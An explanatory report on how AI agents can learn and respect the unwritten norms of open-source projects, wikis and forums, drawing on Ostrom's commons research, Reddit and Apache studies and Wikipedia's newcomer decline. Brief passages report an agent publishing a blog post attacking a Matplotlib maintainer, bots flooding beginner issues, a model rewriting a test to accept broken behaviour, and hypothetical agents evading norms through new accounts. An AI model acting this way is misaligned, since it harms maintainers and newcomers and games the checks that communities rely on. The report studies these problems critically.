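# How AI agents can recognise and respect the unwritten norms of volunteer projects, wikis and forums

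## Shared projects, unwritten norms and the arrival of AI agents

Volunteers write and maintain much of the software, reference text and technical advice that people use every day. Some work on open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, copy and change. Others write for wikis, whose readers can edit the pages, or answer questions on forums. All of these communities take contributions from strangers, and each has its own way of deciding which ones to keep.

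On GitHub, a platform that hosts code for many software projects, outsiders normally cannot change a project's code directly. They propose a change in a pull request, and a maintainer reviews it before either merging it into the project or closing it. Maintainers consider more than whether the code runs. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) summarises earlier research in which acceptance also depended on the change's fit with the project's conventions and design, the contributor's reputation, and how the contributor responded during review.

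Wikis mostly publish changes first and review them afterwards. An edit to a typical Wikipedia article appears at once, and any other editor can undo it. Editors discuss disputed text on the article's discussion page, and administrators, whom the editors choose, can protect a page or block an account. Forums also usually publish posts immediately. Moderators, many of them volunteers too, then remove posts that break the rules, though on some forums they also check a new member's first posts before publishing them.

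AI agents now contribute to volunteer projects, wikis and forums. In this report, an agent is an AI system that takes many steps, such as editing a page or submitting code, with little or no human approval of each one. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts it and gives it instructions.

Someone who drafts a fix with a chatbot's help, checks it, submits it and answers for it has made an AI-assisted contribution. If an agent finds the problem, writes the fix and opens the pull request before any person has reviewed the work, the contribution is autonomous. Some communities treat the two very differently, even when the code is identical. In its *Generative AI Contributions Policy*, The Carpentries, an organisation that teaches computing skills to researchers, accepts AI help that contributors declare but forbids the use of agents to automate contributions. Maintainers often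 cannot tell which kind of contribution they have received. Raskin and colleagues examined pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", meaning low-value generated work, and found that the senders had disclosed any use of AI in only 14% of them.

### What gets used up

Economists sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for everyone else and by how hard it is to keep people out (Hess and Ostrom, 2003, *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*). A sunset is a public good because nobody can fence it off and one person can watch it without leaving less for others. An irrigation system is a common-pool resource because it is also hard to keep farmers away from it, but the water one farmer takes is no longer available to the others.

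Hess and Ostrom also distinguish the resource from the arrangements for using it. Under open access, anyone may take as much as they like, as in Garrett Hardin's 1968 example of a pasture that herders ruin by each adding more cattle. Under common property, a defined group can exclude others and set limits. People have used "commons" for both. Here it means a resource that a community shares and governs by its own rules. Elinor Ostrom drew her design principles from arrangements of this kind.

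Any number of people can download open-source code without using it up, and the same goes for reading an encyclopedia article or a forum answer. But somebody has to review what people submit, and an hour spent on one submission can't be spent on another. Nadia Eghbal made this distinction in *Working in Public* (2020), a book about open-source maintainers. As *notes on eghbal working in public* (2020) quote her, finished code is a public good, while the production of code works more like a commons. Maintainers are worn out by "excessive participation from users vying for a maintainer's attention", as Danco (2020) quotes her in *Making is Show Business now*.

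Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, apply the idea directly to AI. They treat reviewer capacity, the time and expertise available for checking contributions, as a finite resource that every contributor draws on. They add that copying does not use code up, but careless additions can spoil it. Reviewer capacity therefore protects the code. For instance, a model may rewrite a test so that it accepts broken behaviour, and if a tired reviewer lets the change through, everyone who uses the software inherits the fault.

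As an example of how the shortage can arise, suppose a maintainer has 10 hours a week for reviewing and each submission takes her 30 minutes, so she can review 20 a week. If a submission takes 4 hours to prepare, contributors must work 80 hours in total to fill that time. Once preparation takes only 4 minutes, 80 minutes of work is enough, and a single operator can send 60 submissions in the 4 hours that one used to take. Reviewing those 60 would take her 30 hours, or three weeks of her reviewing time.

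The calculation is the same whether the submissions are good or bad, because she has to read them all and may have to read a bad one closely to discover that it is bad. New tools that halved her time per submission would help, but the 60 would still take her a week and a half.

Such bursts do happen. Maintainers of Kyverno, a tool for enforcing policies on cloud systems, saw 20 pull requests open in 15 minutes, according to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts the project. That would be a full week's work for the imaginary maintainer. It is less clear how common such bursts are. Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular GitHub repositories, up to July 2026, for pull requests with a title or label marking them as slop. They found 1,786, in only 76 of the repositories. Half of those 76 had four or fewer, and one had 454. Most of the 1,074 accounts responsible had sent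 just one, and the busiest had sent 52. The search missed any that maintainers closed without marking them this way, so the real load is certainly higher, and one operator can run several accounts. Still, the pattern looks more like many people sending one pull request each than one person sending sixty. If so, a limit on each account would do little to reduce the load.

### The good first issue

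Software projects keep public lists of issues, which are reported bugs and proposed improvements, and maintainers label them so that people can find suitable work. One widely used label is "good first issue", which appears to mark a small task. Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, has used it for years. An earlier version of its *Contributing guide* described these issues as well documented, particularly suited to new contributors, and not requiring a deep understanding of the library's internals. A reader could easily take that description to be only about difficulty.

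The label is also meant to help newcomers get to know the project, have a good experience and come back. CNCF's *Issue Labels for New Contributors* asks maintainers to describe the solution, link the relevant code and some similar examples, and make sure that tests exist before they apply the label. It acknowledges that a maintainer could often have made the change in the time it takes to write all this out. After one or two such tasks, newcomers should move on to harder ones and leave the rest for other beginners. The labelled tasks are therefore scarce, since each can train only one person.

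If an agent correctly fixes a "good first issue", the project gains a small improvement that a maintainer could have made in less time than it took to describe, but loses the chance to teach a beginner. The preparation that makes a task safe for a beginner (the explained solution, the linked code, the ready tests) also makes it about the easiest work an agent could find, and the label is simple to search for. *No Good First Issues* traced an unwanted contribution to a bot whose settings told it to search GitHub for open issues with this label that were no more than 60 days old and had no more than five comments. In early 2026, an agent published a blog post attacking a Matplotlib maintainer who had closed its pull request (Willison, 2026).

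Matplotlib's maintainers explain in the current *Contributing guide* that good first issues are meant to bring in newcomers with a genuine interest in the library, in the hope that they will stay. The maintainers will therefore close AI-generated pull requests for these issues.

AI-assisted work can defeat the same purpose, though less obviously. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) cites a randomised study of developers learning an unfamiliar Python library, in which those who had AI help scored lower afterwards on comprehension and debugging. A beginner who lets a model do the task may get the change merged but miss most of the training.

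The "good first issue" label worked imperfectly even before agents arrived. Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests*, followed 37 popular projects from July 2021 to June 2025 and found that newcomers sent pull requests for only about 27% of the labelled issues. The share of these pull requests that maintainers merged fell from 61.9% to 42.2% over the study. Maintainers also used the label less, on 0.91% of issues before January 2024 and 0.63% from then on, though 21 of the 30 projects that used it showed no significant trend in its use. In two projects, labelling dropped off around the time that maintainers were taking measures against spam, which would fit a surge in generated contributions, but Hoshikawa and colleagues call that link anecdotal.

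### Rules, norms and purposes

A norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about what members may, must or must not do. The good first issue helps to distinguish some things that people tend to treat as the same when they talk about norms.

Matplotlib's statement that it will close AI-generated pull requests for these issues is a written rule, and anyone who opens the guide can find it. A rule in use is the rule that members actually follow and enforce, and it may differ from the text. For example, a project's guide might let anyone take any open issue, while its maintainers always turn experienced developers away from the good first issues. Even a careful reader of that guide would be wrong about which issues an experienced developer could take. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), a study of the AI rules of 67 open-source projects and communities, cites earlier research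 in which written contribution guidelines often diverged from the process that projects actually followed.

Other expectations are neither written down nor regularly enforced. Baltes and colleagues quote a developer who described one such norm as "It's not AI's code, it's my code", meaning that whoever submits a change must be able to stand behind it. They propose that projects make this a written rule.

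An implicit purpose is what members understand a practice or resource to be for when the visible instruction doesn't say. Unlike a rule, it does not tell anyone what to do. Under the older wording, the implicit purpose of Matplotlib's label was to train and keep newcomers. Purposes are harder to find than rules, but they apply to more situations. An agent that knew only a rule against pull requests for good first issues might post the complete solution as a comment instead, without breaking any rule. If it also knew what the issues were for, it could work out that the comment would spoil the exercise just as thoroughly.

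### What newcomers pick up and agents may not

Human newcomers also misread unwritten norms, and communities have long had ways of correcting them. Matplotlib's maintainers advise new contributors to follow existing discussions and reviews for context. They hold a monthly meeting for newcomers and run a chat room where beginners can ask about anything. They also ask each beginner to wait until a first pull request has been merged or closed before opening another. Newcomers who go through this process learn many things that nobody states outright.

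An operator may give an AI agent an issue and a copy of the code, and the agent may start work without reading any past discussions. Better instructions could partly fix this, since an agent can read a year of old reviews far faster than a person could. An agent may also remember nothing from one session to the next unless somebody has given it a way to keep notes, so a maintainer who spends review time explaining a convention on Monday may see the same mistake on Thursday.

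Someone who hopes to join a project cares what its members think, and a ban would hurt. An agent may have no such stake in the community, and its operator may not be paying attention or may open another account after a ban.

Each of these problems gets worse when an agent acts in many places at once. A newcomer who misunderstands the "good first issue" label annoys one project and gets corrected there. The label-searching bot could repeat the same mistake in hundreds of projects in a day, while each project's maintainers would see only one odd pull request. The bot can't learn a single correct reading of the label, because some projects forbid what others welcome. It may not learn much from rejection either, since in most of the cases that Raskin and colleagues examined, the maintainer closed or marked the pull request without giving a reason.

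None of these is a fixed property of AI systems. Operators and developers can change what an agent reads before it acts, what it remembers and how widely it operates, and communities can change how much they explain. How could an agent work out what a shared project is for and act accordingly, and how can communities make that possible?

The evidence varies widely in kind. Field studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems show how people have sustained shared resources under their own rules, though those people dealt with neighbours, not software. Online communities leave records of corrections and reversals from which an observer can infer unwritten norms. Case reports describe particular conflicts between agents and communities in detail. Data from code repositories show how often maintainers accept agents' work, but finding out why usually requires interviews and communities'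 written policies. Simulations and tests of language models examine how norms are learned and applied under conditions much simpler than a real project. Engineering designs offer mechanisms, some of which nobody has yet tried in a working community.

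## Field studies of commons: Ostrom's design principles

Some villages have shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries without wearing them out or having an outside authority run them. Other groups have nearly ruined a shared resource by overfishing or overpumping. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) compared successes with failures to find out what the lasting arrangements had in common.

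Ostrom relied mainly on fieldwork by anthropologists, historians, foresters and others, who had described thousands of cases but seldom cited work from outside their own disciplines. She and her colleagues kept the studies that were based on long fieldwork and described the resource, its users, their rules and the results. They wanted to know which rules worked best. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) report in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* that the long-lived systems shared some features, but not particular rules. Even Spanish irrigation districts fairly close to one another divided their water in quite different ways.

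Ostrom therefore looked for broader principles behind the rules. Her successful cases were mountain villages in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The youngest was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000. She found eight principles:

1. Boundaries: it is clear who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
2. Fit: the rules on use suit local conditions and match what users must contribute in work, materials or money.
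3. Collective choice: most people who live under the everyday rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitoring: the people who watch over the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to them.
5. Graduated sanctions: the penalty depends on how serious the breach was and on the circumstances.
6. Conflict resolution: users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
7. Right to organise: outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
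8. Nesting: in larger systems, small groups handle these tasks within bigger ones.

### How Valencia shares its water

The farmland around Valencia, Spain, gets too little rain for its crops, and the flow of the river that feeds its canals varies greatly from year to year. In 1435, 84 farmers from two of the canals met to approve written regulations, some of which were already old customs. The right to water belongs to particular plots of land, so everyone knows who has it. When water is low, as it usually is, the farmers on each canal take turns in a fixed order. On his turn, a farmer may take as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none. If he isn't ready, he misses his turn. In a severe drought, the crops that most need water get it first.

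The farmers on each canal elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must farm there himself. He employs guards, but the farmers do much of the watching themselves, because the next in line is already waiting at his gate. Every Thursday the syndics of seven canals sit as a court outside the cathedral. They hear disputes in public, without lawyers, and decide at once. Afterwards they can meet as a committee to discuss matters that affect all seven canals, such as when to declare a shortage.

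Surviving records from Castellón, where medieval farmers ran a very similar system, list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Ostrom estimates that about 200 a year were for taking water illegally. With roughly 1,000 farmers who each had about 25 chances to steal, that is less than 1% of the opportunities. The guards must have missed some thefts, but even four times as many would come to only about 3%. Yet the fines were a few pennies at most, and stolen water could save a season's crop.

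Ostrom uses an idea from Margaret Levi's work on taxation to explain why such small fines were enough. People comply willingly as long as they believe that others do too, and they believe it partly because somebody catches those who don't. Catching an offender ends the breach, shows him that other people would also get caught, and damages his reputation for reliability. A heavy fine on someone who broke a rule once, in a desperate season, might only make him resentful.

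### Rules behind the rules

Ostrom distinguishes three levels of rules. Operational rules govern everyday decisions, such as when a farmer may open his gate. Collective-choice rules govern how people make and change operational rules. Constitutional rules determine who may take part in that process and how they set it up. In a software project, "every change needs a test" would be an operational rule, a requirement that two maintainers approve any change to the contributing guide would be a collective-choice rule, and the procedure for becoming a maintainer would be a constitutional rule. An agent that reads only the contributing guide may learn the operational rules without learning who can grant an exception.

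Some working rules appear in no official document. Fishers around Port Lameron, Nova Scotia, had divided their waters into zones for different kinds of gear. When a man from a neighbouring harbour laid his line across a local fisher's, the local man complained over the radio, other listeners supported him, and the intruder apologised. Federal officials nevertheless presumed that the whole coast was open to anyone and tried to write one set of regulations for all of it. Ostrom classed the local arrangement as fragile, partly because the government did not recognise it. An AI agent would make the same mistake as the officials if it found no written rule and concluded that no rule existed.

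### How well the principles hold up

Ostrom derived the principles from her long-lived cases, so those cases cannot test them. The failed cases she studied are more informative. None met more than three of the eight principles, and two Turkish fisheries met none. Three groundwater basins near Los Angeles met two principles while their users were racing to pump out the water, and all eight after the users had negotiated limits and set up institutions to manage the basins. Ostrom still called her list speculative and did not claim that every principle was necessary.

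Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and scored each from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive). For the more subjective judgements, two people scored each study separately, and the lower score counted when they disagreed. The average was 3.73. Nine purely theoretical works averaged 2.33, which means much of the opposition came from argument rather than fieldwork.

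They also coded 77 individual cases, recording whether each had succeeded and which principles were present. They split three of the principles in two: boundaries (of the group and of the resource), fit (with local conditions, and between costs and benefits) and monitoring (whether monitors exist, and whether they answer to users). Few cases had information on every principle, so the totals in the table differ.

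| Principle | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries of the group | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Boundaries of the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Fit with local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to costs | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Collective choice | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors exist | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
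| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Conflict resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nesting | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Success was more common where each principle was present, and the association was statistically significant at the usual 5% level for every principle except nesting. Whether monitors answered to the users made an especially large difference. In their revised list, Cox and colleagues kept the divisions of the boundaries and fit principles, but divided monitoring into watching the users and watching the resource.

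These are associations, and in some cases the outcome may have caused the practice. One study of Indian forests found that guarded forests were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards after the forest had deteriorated. Critics also argue that the list leaves out important factors, such as trust within the group and pressure from outside markets. Cox and colleagues accept that the list is incomplete and treat the principles as conditions that make success more likely but do not guarantee it.

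### A grammar for single norms

The design principles describe whole communities. For individual norms, *A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom, 1995) proposed a way of breaking statements into five parts, which Crawford and Ostrom revised in a chapter of Ostrom (2005). The table applies the five parts to a version of CNCF's advice on when newcomers should stop taking good first issues.

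| Part | What it holds | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Whom the statement applies to | Contributors who have finished two good first issues |
| Deontic | Whether they may, must or must not | Must not |
| Aim | The action or outcome in question | Take another good first issue |
| Conditions | When and where it applies | At any time, anywhere in the project |
| Or else | The penalty for a breach | None |

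A statement with the first four parts is a norm. Without "must not", this one would be a shared strategy. Contributors who had finished two such issues would move on because it seemed sensible, and nobody would think it wrong if one of them didn't. Adding a penalty to the norm, such as "or else a maintainer will give the issue to someone else", could make it a rule.

On this account, adding those words to a guide would not be enough to make a rule. The community must have decided on the penalty collectively, somebody must be responsible for noticing breaches, and another norm or rule must allow or require somebody to impose the penalty. "Norm" here has a narrower meaning than in everyday use, where it also covers expectations with penalties attached.

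Crawford and Ostrom use simple game theory to show how a norm can work without a penalty. Two contributors, for example, can each check their own work or leave the checking to others. If both check, each gets a payoff of 0.6. If neither does, each gets 0.2. If only one checks, the one who checks gets 0 and the other gets 1. Each does better by not checking, whatever the other does. A norm adds rewards for keeping it, such as pride or a good name, and drawbacks to breaking it, such as guilt or a bad name. Once these add up to more than 0.4, the most either can gain by not checking, both do better by checking.

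Pride and guilt can lead people to follow norms even when nobody is watching, but reputation depends on other people finding out what they did. An agent may respond to neither unless its developer has trained it to give weight to norms or its operator cares what the project's members think.

The five parts leave out the reason for a norm. The "aim" is only the action or outcome that the statement regulates. An outcome comes closer to a reason than an action does. One of Ostrom's examples forbids villagers to let their animals trample the irrigation channels, and leaves them to decide how to prevent it. But the rule still doesn't mention that the channels have to carry water to the fields, so a villager who crushed a channel with a cart would not have broken the rule.

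The same gap would matter for good first issues. If an agent opened a new account for every task, none of its accounts would ever have finished two good first issues. The agent could then work through the project's entire list without breaking the norm as the table states it, leaving none for beginners.

People can also exploit such gaps. Ostrom imagines a village where each irrigator must send one person for one day to clean the canals. A family could send a small child and argue that it had complied. She gives this as one reason communities need a way to settle what counts as a breach.

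Knowing a rule's purpose can also help explain a breach. On common land in the Japanese village of Hirano, a guard found thirty people cutting poles before the official opening day. Some were heads of leading households. They needed the poles to support their vegetables, and they believed the headman had set the date too late to save the crop. The village fined them, but accepted a donation to the school instead of the usual sake. Someone who knew only the rule could not have told these people from ordinary thieves. An agent that stored norms in the five-part form would need to record each norm's purpose separately.

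### From canals to wikis and code

Ostrom and others later used her approach to study digital commons. She and Charlotte Hess adapted her framework to shared information in their edited collection *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007), using the example of repositories where researchers deposit their papers.

In *The Hidden Order of Wikipedia* (2007), Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and Matthew McKeon used Ostrom's work on commons to study how Wikipedia editors choose "featured articles", the ones they consider the encyclopedia's best. Wiki software imposes little structure, yet the editors were following well-defined procedures that they had built themselves. The study supports the idea that online volunteers can make and keep their own rules, though it covers only one unusually well-organised process.

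In *Internet Success* (2012), Charles Schweik and Robert English worked on a far larger scale, using a survey of developers and data on more than 170,000 projects on SourceForge, an older code-hosting platform. They looked for what distinguished projects that kept releasing useful software from those their developers abandoned. A project can keep releasing software while it exhausts its maintainers or drives newcomers away, so the study is better evidence about whether projects survive than about how they integrate newcomers.

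### What an agent newcomer changes

All of this research concerned people, so how far each principle applies to agents is a matter of inference. Ostrom's largest case had about 15,000 users, and the users in all her cases depended heavily on the resource for income. Singleton and Taylor, two of the critics Cox and colleagues discuss, argue that the successful groups lasted because each was a "community of mutually vulnerable actors". An agent's operator may not be vulnerable in this way, and can leave a project whose maintainers have burned out.

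Boundaries are the most obvious difficulty. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a stranger who bought land did not automatically gain the right to graze cattle on the shared pasture, because the villagers decided whom to admit. Online, accounts are usually free, and a stranger's pull request takes up maintainers' time before they have decided whether to admit the stranger. Projects could make entry stricter, or they could leave boundaries vague and negotiate access as the need arises, as some herders in the African Sahel do with one another's land. Open projects have long worked in a similar way, but negotiating also takes time, and agents could ask far more often than herders do.

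The principle of fit has two parts, and an agent could satisfy one by reading a project's guide and past reviews before it starts. The other part, keeping benefits in proportion to costs, is harder. Since 1517, Törbel has allowed no villager to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. This rule tied each family's share of the common grass to what it could produce itself. The effort of preparing a contribution used to limit submissions in a similar way without a rule, but agents have removed much of that effort.

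Collective choice becomes awkward if agents can outnumber members. If a forum settles its rules in an open discussion and one operator's 50 agents all join in, they could look like a majority. The Japanese villages Ostrom described faced a milder version of this problem, since some families were much larger than others. They gave rights to the common land to households rather than individuals, and a household needed the village's permission to split into several. An online community could likewise count operators instead of agents, but it would need to know which operator ran each agent.

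Reviewing pull requests takes more work than monitoring in Valencia, where the next farmer is standing there anyway, so a community might want its own agents to help. It would then matter whom those agents were accountable to. In one forest in Nepal, the villagers paid the guards and supervised them. In another, the local authorities paid the guards, the villagers did not supervise them, and people were beginning to take too much wood. By analogy, a monitoring agent that the maintainers could correct or switch off would be safer than one that answered only to the company hosting the project.

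Graduated sanctions depend heavily on the offender having something to lose. Closing a pull request ends the breach, but an agent with a day-old account has no reputation to damage. If the operator keeps opening new accounts, each breach will look like a first offence and the penalties will never rise. Sanctions should work better on an operator whom the community can identify and who wants to keep contributing. There is still a case for starting gently, since the operator may be a beginner who has made an honest mistake.

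To resolve a conflict, each side needs someone who can speak for it. An agent can answer a complaint within seconds, but it cannot promise that the behaviour will stop unless its operator has given it the authority to do so. A quick way to reach the operator might help more than a long exchange with the agent.

The last two principles can conflict. A group of projects, or the platform that hosts them, may be able to deal with an operator who causes trouble in many places better than any single project could. But a platform that imposed a single AI policy on every project would override their right to organise, much as the Canadian officials did around Port Lameron.

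## Records of online communities: how unwritten norms show themselves

Ostrom used a surviving record of fines to estimate how often farmers in Castellón stole water. Online communities leave much fuller records. A wiki keeps the old versions of its pages, a code platform keeps the discussion of a rejected change next to the change, and a forum often shows where a moderator has removed a comment. Researchers have used these records to work out unwritten norms. An AI agent could read many of the same records before it acts, though they have gaps that could mislead it.

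### Norms in removed comments

Volunteers moderate Reddit's many forums, called subreddits. A subreddit can have its own written rules on top of the site's policies, but about half have none. To find out which norms moderators enforce in practice, *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) studied 2.8 million comments that moderators removed between May 2016 and March 2017 from the 100 English-language subreddits with the most removals.

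Once a moderator removes a comment, its text disappears from public view, so the researchers copied comments as people posted them and checked a day later which ones were gone. They discarded about a million replies to removed comments, because moderators often remove replies along with the original comment.

For each subreddit, the researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on its removed comments and an equal number that had stayed up. They ran all 100 classifiers on all 2.8 million removed comments to estimate what each subreddit's moderators would have done with comments from elsewhere. They grouped the subreddits whose classifiers tended to give the same results and sorted the comments into 100 topics. Three people read examples from each topic and tried to name the norm the comments had broken.

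"The Internet's Hidden Rules", a study of Reddit, identified 8 norms that held in almost all the subreddits it covered, including norms against personal attacks, racist abuse and criticising the moderators. Another 21 held only in certain groups of subreddits. In one group, which included several science and history forums, moderators removed jokes and personal reactions. Another 15 were specific to single subreddits. On r/AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum, moderators removed comments that cited Wikipedia, although no written rule forbade it.

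Moderators of some subreddits also removed comments that only said thank you, so an agent that posted one out of ordinary politeness would break a norm there. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that thanks are useful to the two people involved but clutter the discussion for everyone else. This explanation is plausible, but the removals alone can't confirm it.

The evidence is stronger for the widely shared norms than for the local ones. The classifiers made many mistakes (their average F1 score, which reflects both missed removals and false alarms, was 71.4%). A comment counted as evidence of a site-wide norm only if at least 96 of the 100 classifiers predicted its removal, so one classifier's errors mattered little. The evidence for a single subreddit's norm depends heavily on one classifier, whose errors could look like local customs. Some of the norms attributed to groups of subreddits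 are doubtful too. One group of 43 subreddits supposedly had a norm against "excessive hedging", but the example comment reads like part of a quarrel, and moderators may have removed it for some other reason.

In 32 of the 100 topics, the three readers could not tell what norm the comments had broken. They were outsiders to most of these forums and saw the comments without the surrounding conversation. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021) addressed part of this problem with a dataset that includes the conversation and the type of rule broken.

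### Written rules and daily practice

The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, runs an Incubator where new projects learn its practices before it admits them. Apache expects these projects to conduct their business on public mailing lists. In *Do We Run How We Say We Run?*, Chakraborti, Atkisson and colleagues (2023) used these lists to compare Apache's written policies with what 208 projects did. They split the policies into 422 rules and extracted about two million descriptions of activities from developers' emails. Software then identified recurring activities, such as voting on a release, and sorted them into 42 topics that the rules also covered.

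The number of rules on a topic was only weakly correlated with how much developers did about it (0.23), and even that could easily have been chance. Apache's rules were mostly about administration, such as committees and licensing. Few covered organising patches and bug reports, which developers put a lot of work into. An agent that used the number of rules on each topic to judge what members care about would misjudge it.

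On topics where Apache had more rules, though, developers described their activities in words closer to those rules, with a correlation of 0.744. Chakraborti and colleagues take this as a sign that projects had absorbed the policies. But they scored each activity against the most similar rule in its topic, so topics with more rules offered more chances of a close match, which could account for part of the correlation. Similar wording also doesn't prove compliance, since an email can describe a vote in the policy's terms even if the vote broke the rules.

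Of the 422 rules, 106 hardly came up in the emails. People may have ignored some of these and accepted others so fully that nobody needed to bring them up, but the lack of discussion doesn't show which.

The lists also contain conventions that Apache never wrote down. Apache lets each project decide whether somebody must review a change before it enters the shared code or may do so afterwards. When the developers of NetBeans, a programming tool, discussed which to choose in 2017, one of them said that most Apache projects reviewed changes afterwards, but suggested reviewing first for code about to go into a release. An agent that had read only Apache's policies wouldn't know which convention applied.

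Even when projects describe their arrangements, they can use the same words to mean different things. In *Governance in Practice*, Oliveira (2026) compared how projects define roles and found that identical titles carried different responsibilities. An agent could therefore be wrong to assume that "maintainers" in two projects may approve the same things.

Old versions of the rules can help. According to *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (2025), prominent projects on GitHub increasingly store their governance documents alongside their code, so the software that tracks changes to the code also saves past versions of the rules. In *A Human Behavioral Baseline for Collective Governance in Software Projects*, Noori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared earlier and later versions from 710 projects. Over time, the documents defined more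 roles and actions, but the mix of rules changed little.

In *From Collaboration to Regulation*, Qiu, Yang and Zhou (2026) traced the rules of three large machine-learning projects, PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, through more than 1,700 revisions. Rules about everyday work, such as how to submit a change, generally appeared earlier and changed more often than rules about roles and authority. Over time, the rules also spread across more files for particular tasks or roles, so someone who reads only the main contributing guide may miss many of them.

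Qiu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which maintainers often wrote a rule only after something had gone wrong. The discussion around a new rule may therefore reveal a purpose that the rule leaves out. A project may have no rule on some point because nobody has caused trouble there yet.

### What a pull request's fate reveals

The visible features of closed and merged pull requests may teach an agent very little about what maintainers want. Among the 1,117 newcomer pull requests for good first issues that Hoshikawa and colleagues studied, the merged and unmerged ones did not differ significantly in amount of code, number of files changed or description length. Descriptions grew by 57% over the four years studied, while maintainers merged a smaller share of the pull requests. An agent could imitate the size and layout of successful pull requests without learning why maintainers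 accepted them.

Merged changes received more reviews than unmerged ones (a median of two, against one). This doesn't show that discussion gets a change accepted, because maintainers may spend more time on work they already expect to merge, and some projects require a review before any merge.

Review comments are more informative about reasons, but maintainers do more in a review than check code. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, describe review as both quality control and a way for projects to allocate responsibility. Qiu and colleagues cite studies in which reviewers and contributors also used reviews to build trust and form impressions of one another. The speed of a reply also seems to matter. *Is It Enough to Recommend Tasks to Newcomers?* (2023) cites a finding by Jensen and colleagues that newcomers who got a timely reply, especially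 within 48 hours, were more likely to take part again.

A maintainer who patiently explains a small mistake may do so because she hopes the newcomer will stay, but she usually doesn't say this in her public comment. An agent that learned from such exchanges might conclude that maintainers are happy to correct small mistakes for anyone, no matter how many pull requests they receive.

### How Wikipedia lost well-meaning newcomers

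The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) investigated whether the community's own defences had driven newcomers away.

To rule out the possibility that newcomers had simply become worse, five raters judged their first edits from 2001 to 2011 without seeing the dates. The share of newcomers who were at least trying to help fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, but then stayed fairly steady.

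In the first half of 2006, 6.1% of these well-meaning newcomers had at least one edit from their first session reverted by other editors. A year later, 18.2% did. Over the same period, the share who came back to edit two to six months after their first session fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. The raters had the impression that most of these reverts came from misunderstandings about the community's norms.

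Wikipedia's rapid growth had also brought more vandalism, and volunteers had built tools to deal with it. One of them, Huggle, shows users a queue of suspicious edits and lets them reject each one with a single click. By 2010, tools accounted for about 40% of the reverts of edits by well-meaning newcomers, up from none in early 2006.

The tools also changed what happened after a revert. A widely cited Wikipedia essay encourages editors to make changes boldly, revert those they disagree with, and then discuss the disagreement. When new editors tried to start that discussion, people who had reverted them by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010. Huggle users replied 7% of the time on average, and the major bots never did, because nobody had programmed them to. In practice, many newcomers could no longer expect a discussion after a revert, although the essay still advised one.

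Newcomers whose edits were reverted were less likely to stay, and those reverted with a tool were even less likely to, though the estimate for tools was imprecise. These are associations, and the reverted newcomers may have differed from the others in ways the raters missed. Newcomers also became less likely to stay over the years even after the analysis accounted for reverts, so strict enforcement probably explains only part of the loss. The tools also saved volunteers much work, and without them more vandalism would have remained on the site.

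Meanwhile, the written rules became harder to change. Editors accepted 27 of 217 proposed policies and guidelines in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006. By 2011 there were only 16 proposals. Newer editors were more likely than established ones to have their changes to policy pages reverted, and many people instead wrote essays, which nobody has to follow. An agent could learn from these essays what some editors want, but it would have to check elsewhere whether anyone enforces those preferences.

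Software projects that build filters against careless AI contributions could repeat Wikipedia's experience. A beginner's first pull request may contain mistakes similar to an agent's, and a beginner whose request is automatically rejected may not try again.

### Posting the rules where people will see them

Strict rules do not always put people off. *Shaping Online Dialogue* (2023) found more interaction in Reddit communities whose rules focused more on restricting content. That could be because busy communities need more restrictions, so an experiment gives better evidence.

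In *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, Matias (2016) ran an experiment with the moderators of r/science, which had 13.5 million subscribers. For 29 days, software randomly chose which discussions would have a message at the top. The message said that r/science had 1,200 moderators and warned that they would remove jokes, memes, abuse, medical advice and anything off-topic. The moderators arranged not to see which discussions had the message, so it could not influence their decisions.

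The published analysis covered 2,190 discussions of journal articles, with 18,264 comments from newcomers. Without the message, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of complying with the rules, according to the paper as quoted in Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*. The message raised that chance by about 8 percentage points and increased the number of newcomer comments by 70% on average.

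Better compliance didn't necessarily mean less work for moderators. Without the message, they would remove about 48 of every 100 newcomer comments. With it, 170 comments would arrive instead of 100, and moderators would remove about 66 of them, even at the lower removal rate. In a first analysis of the experiment, Matias (2016) found that removals of all comments rose by 36.1% in ordinary discussions.

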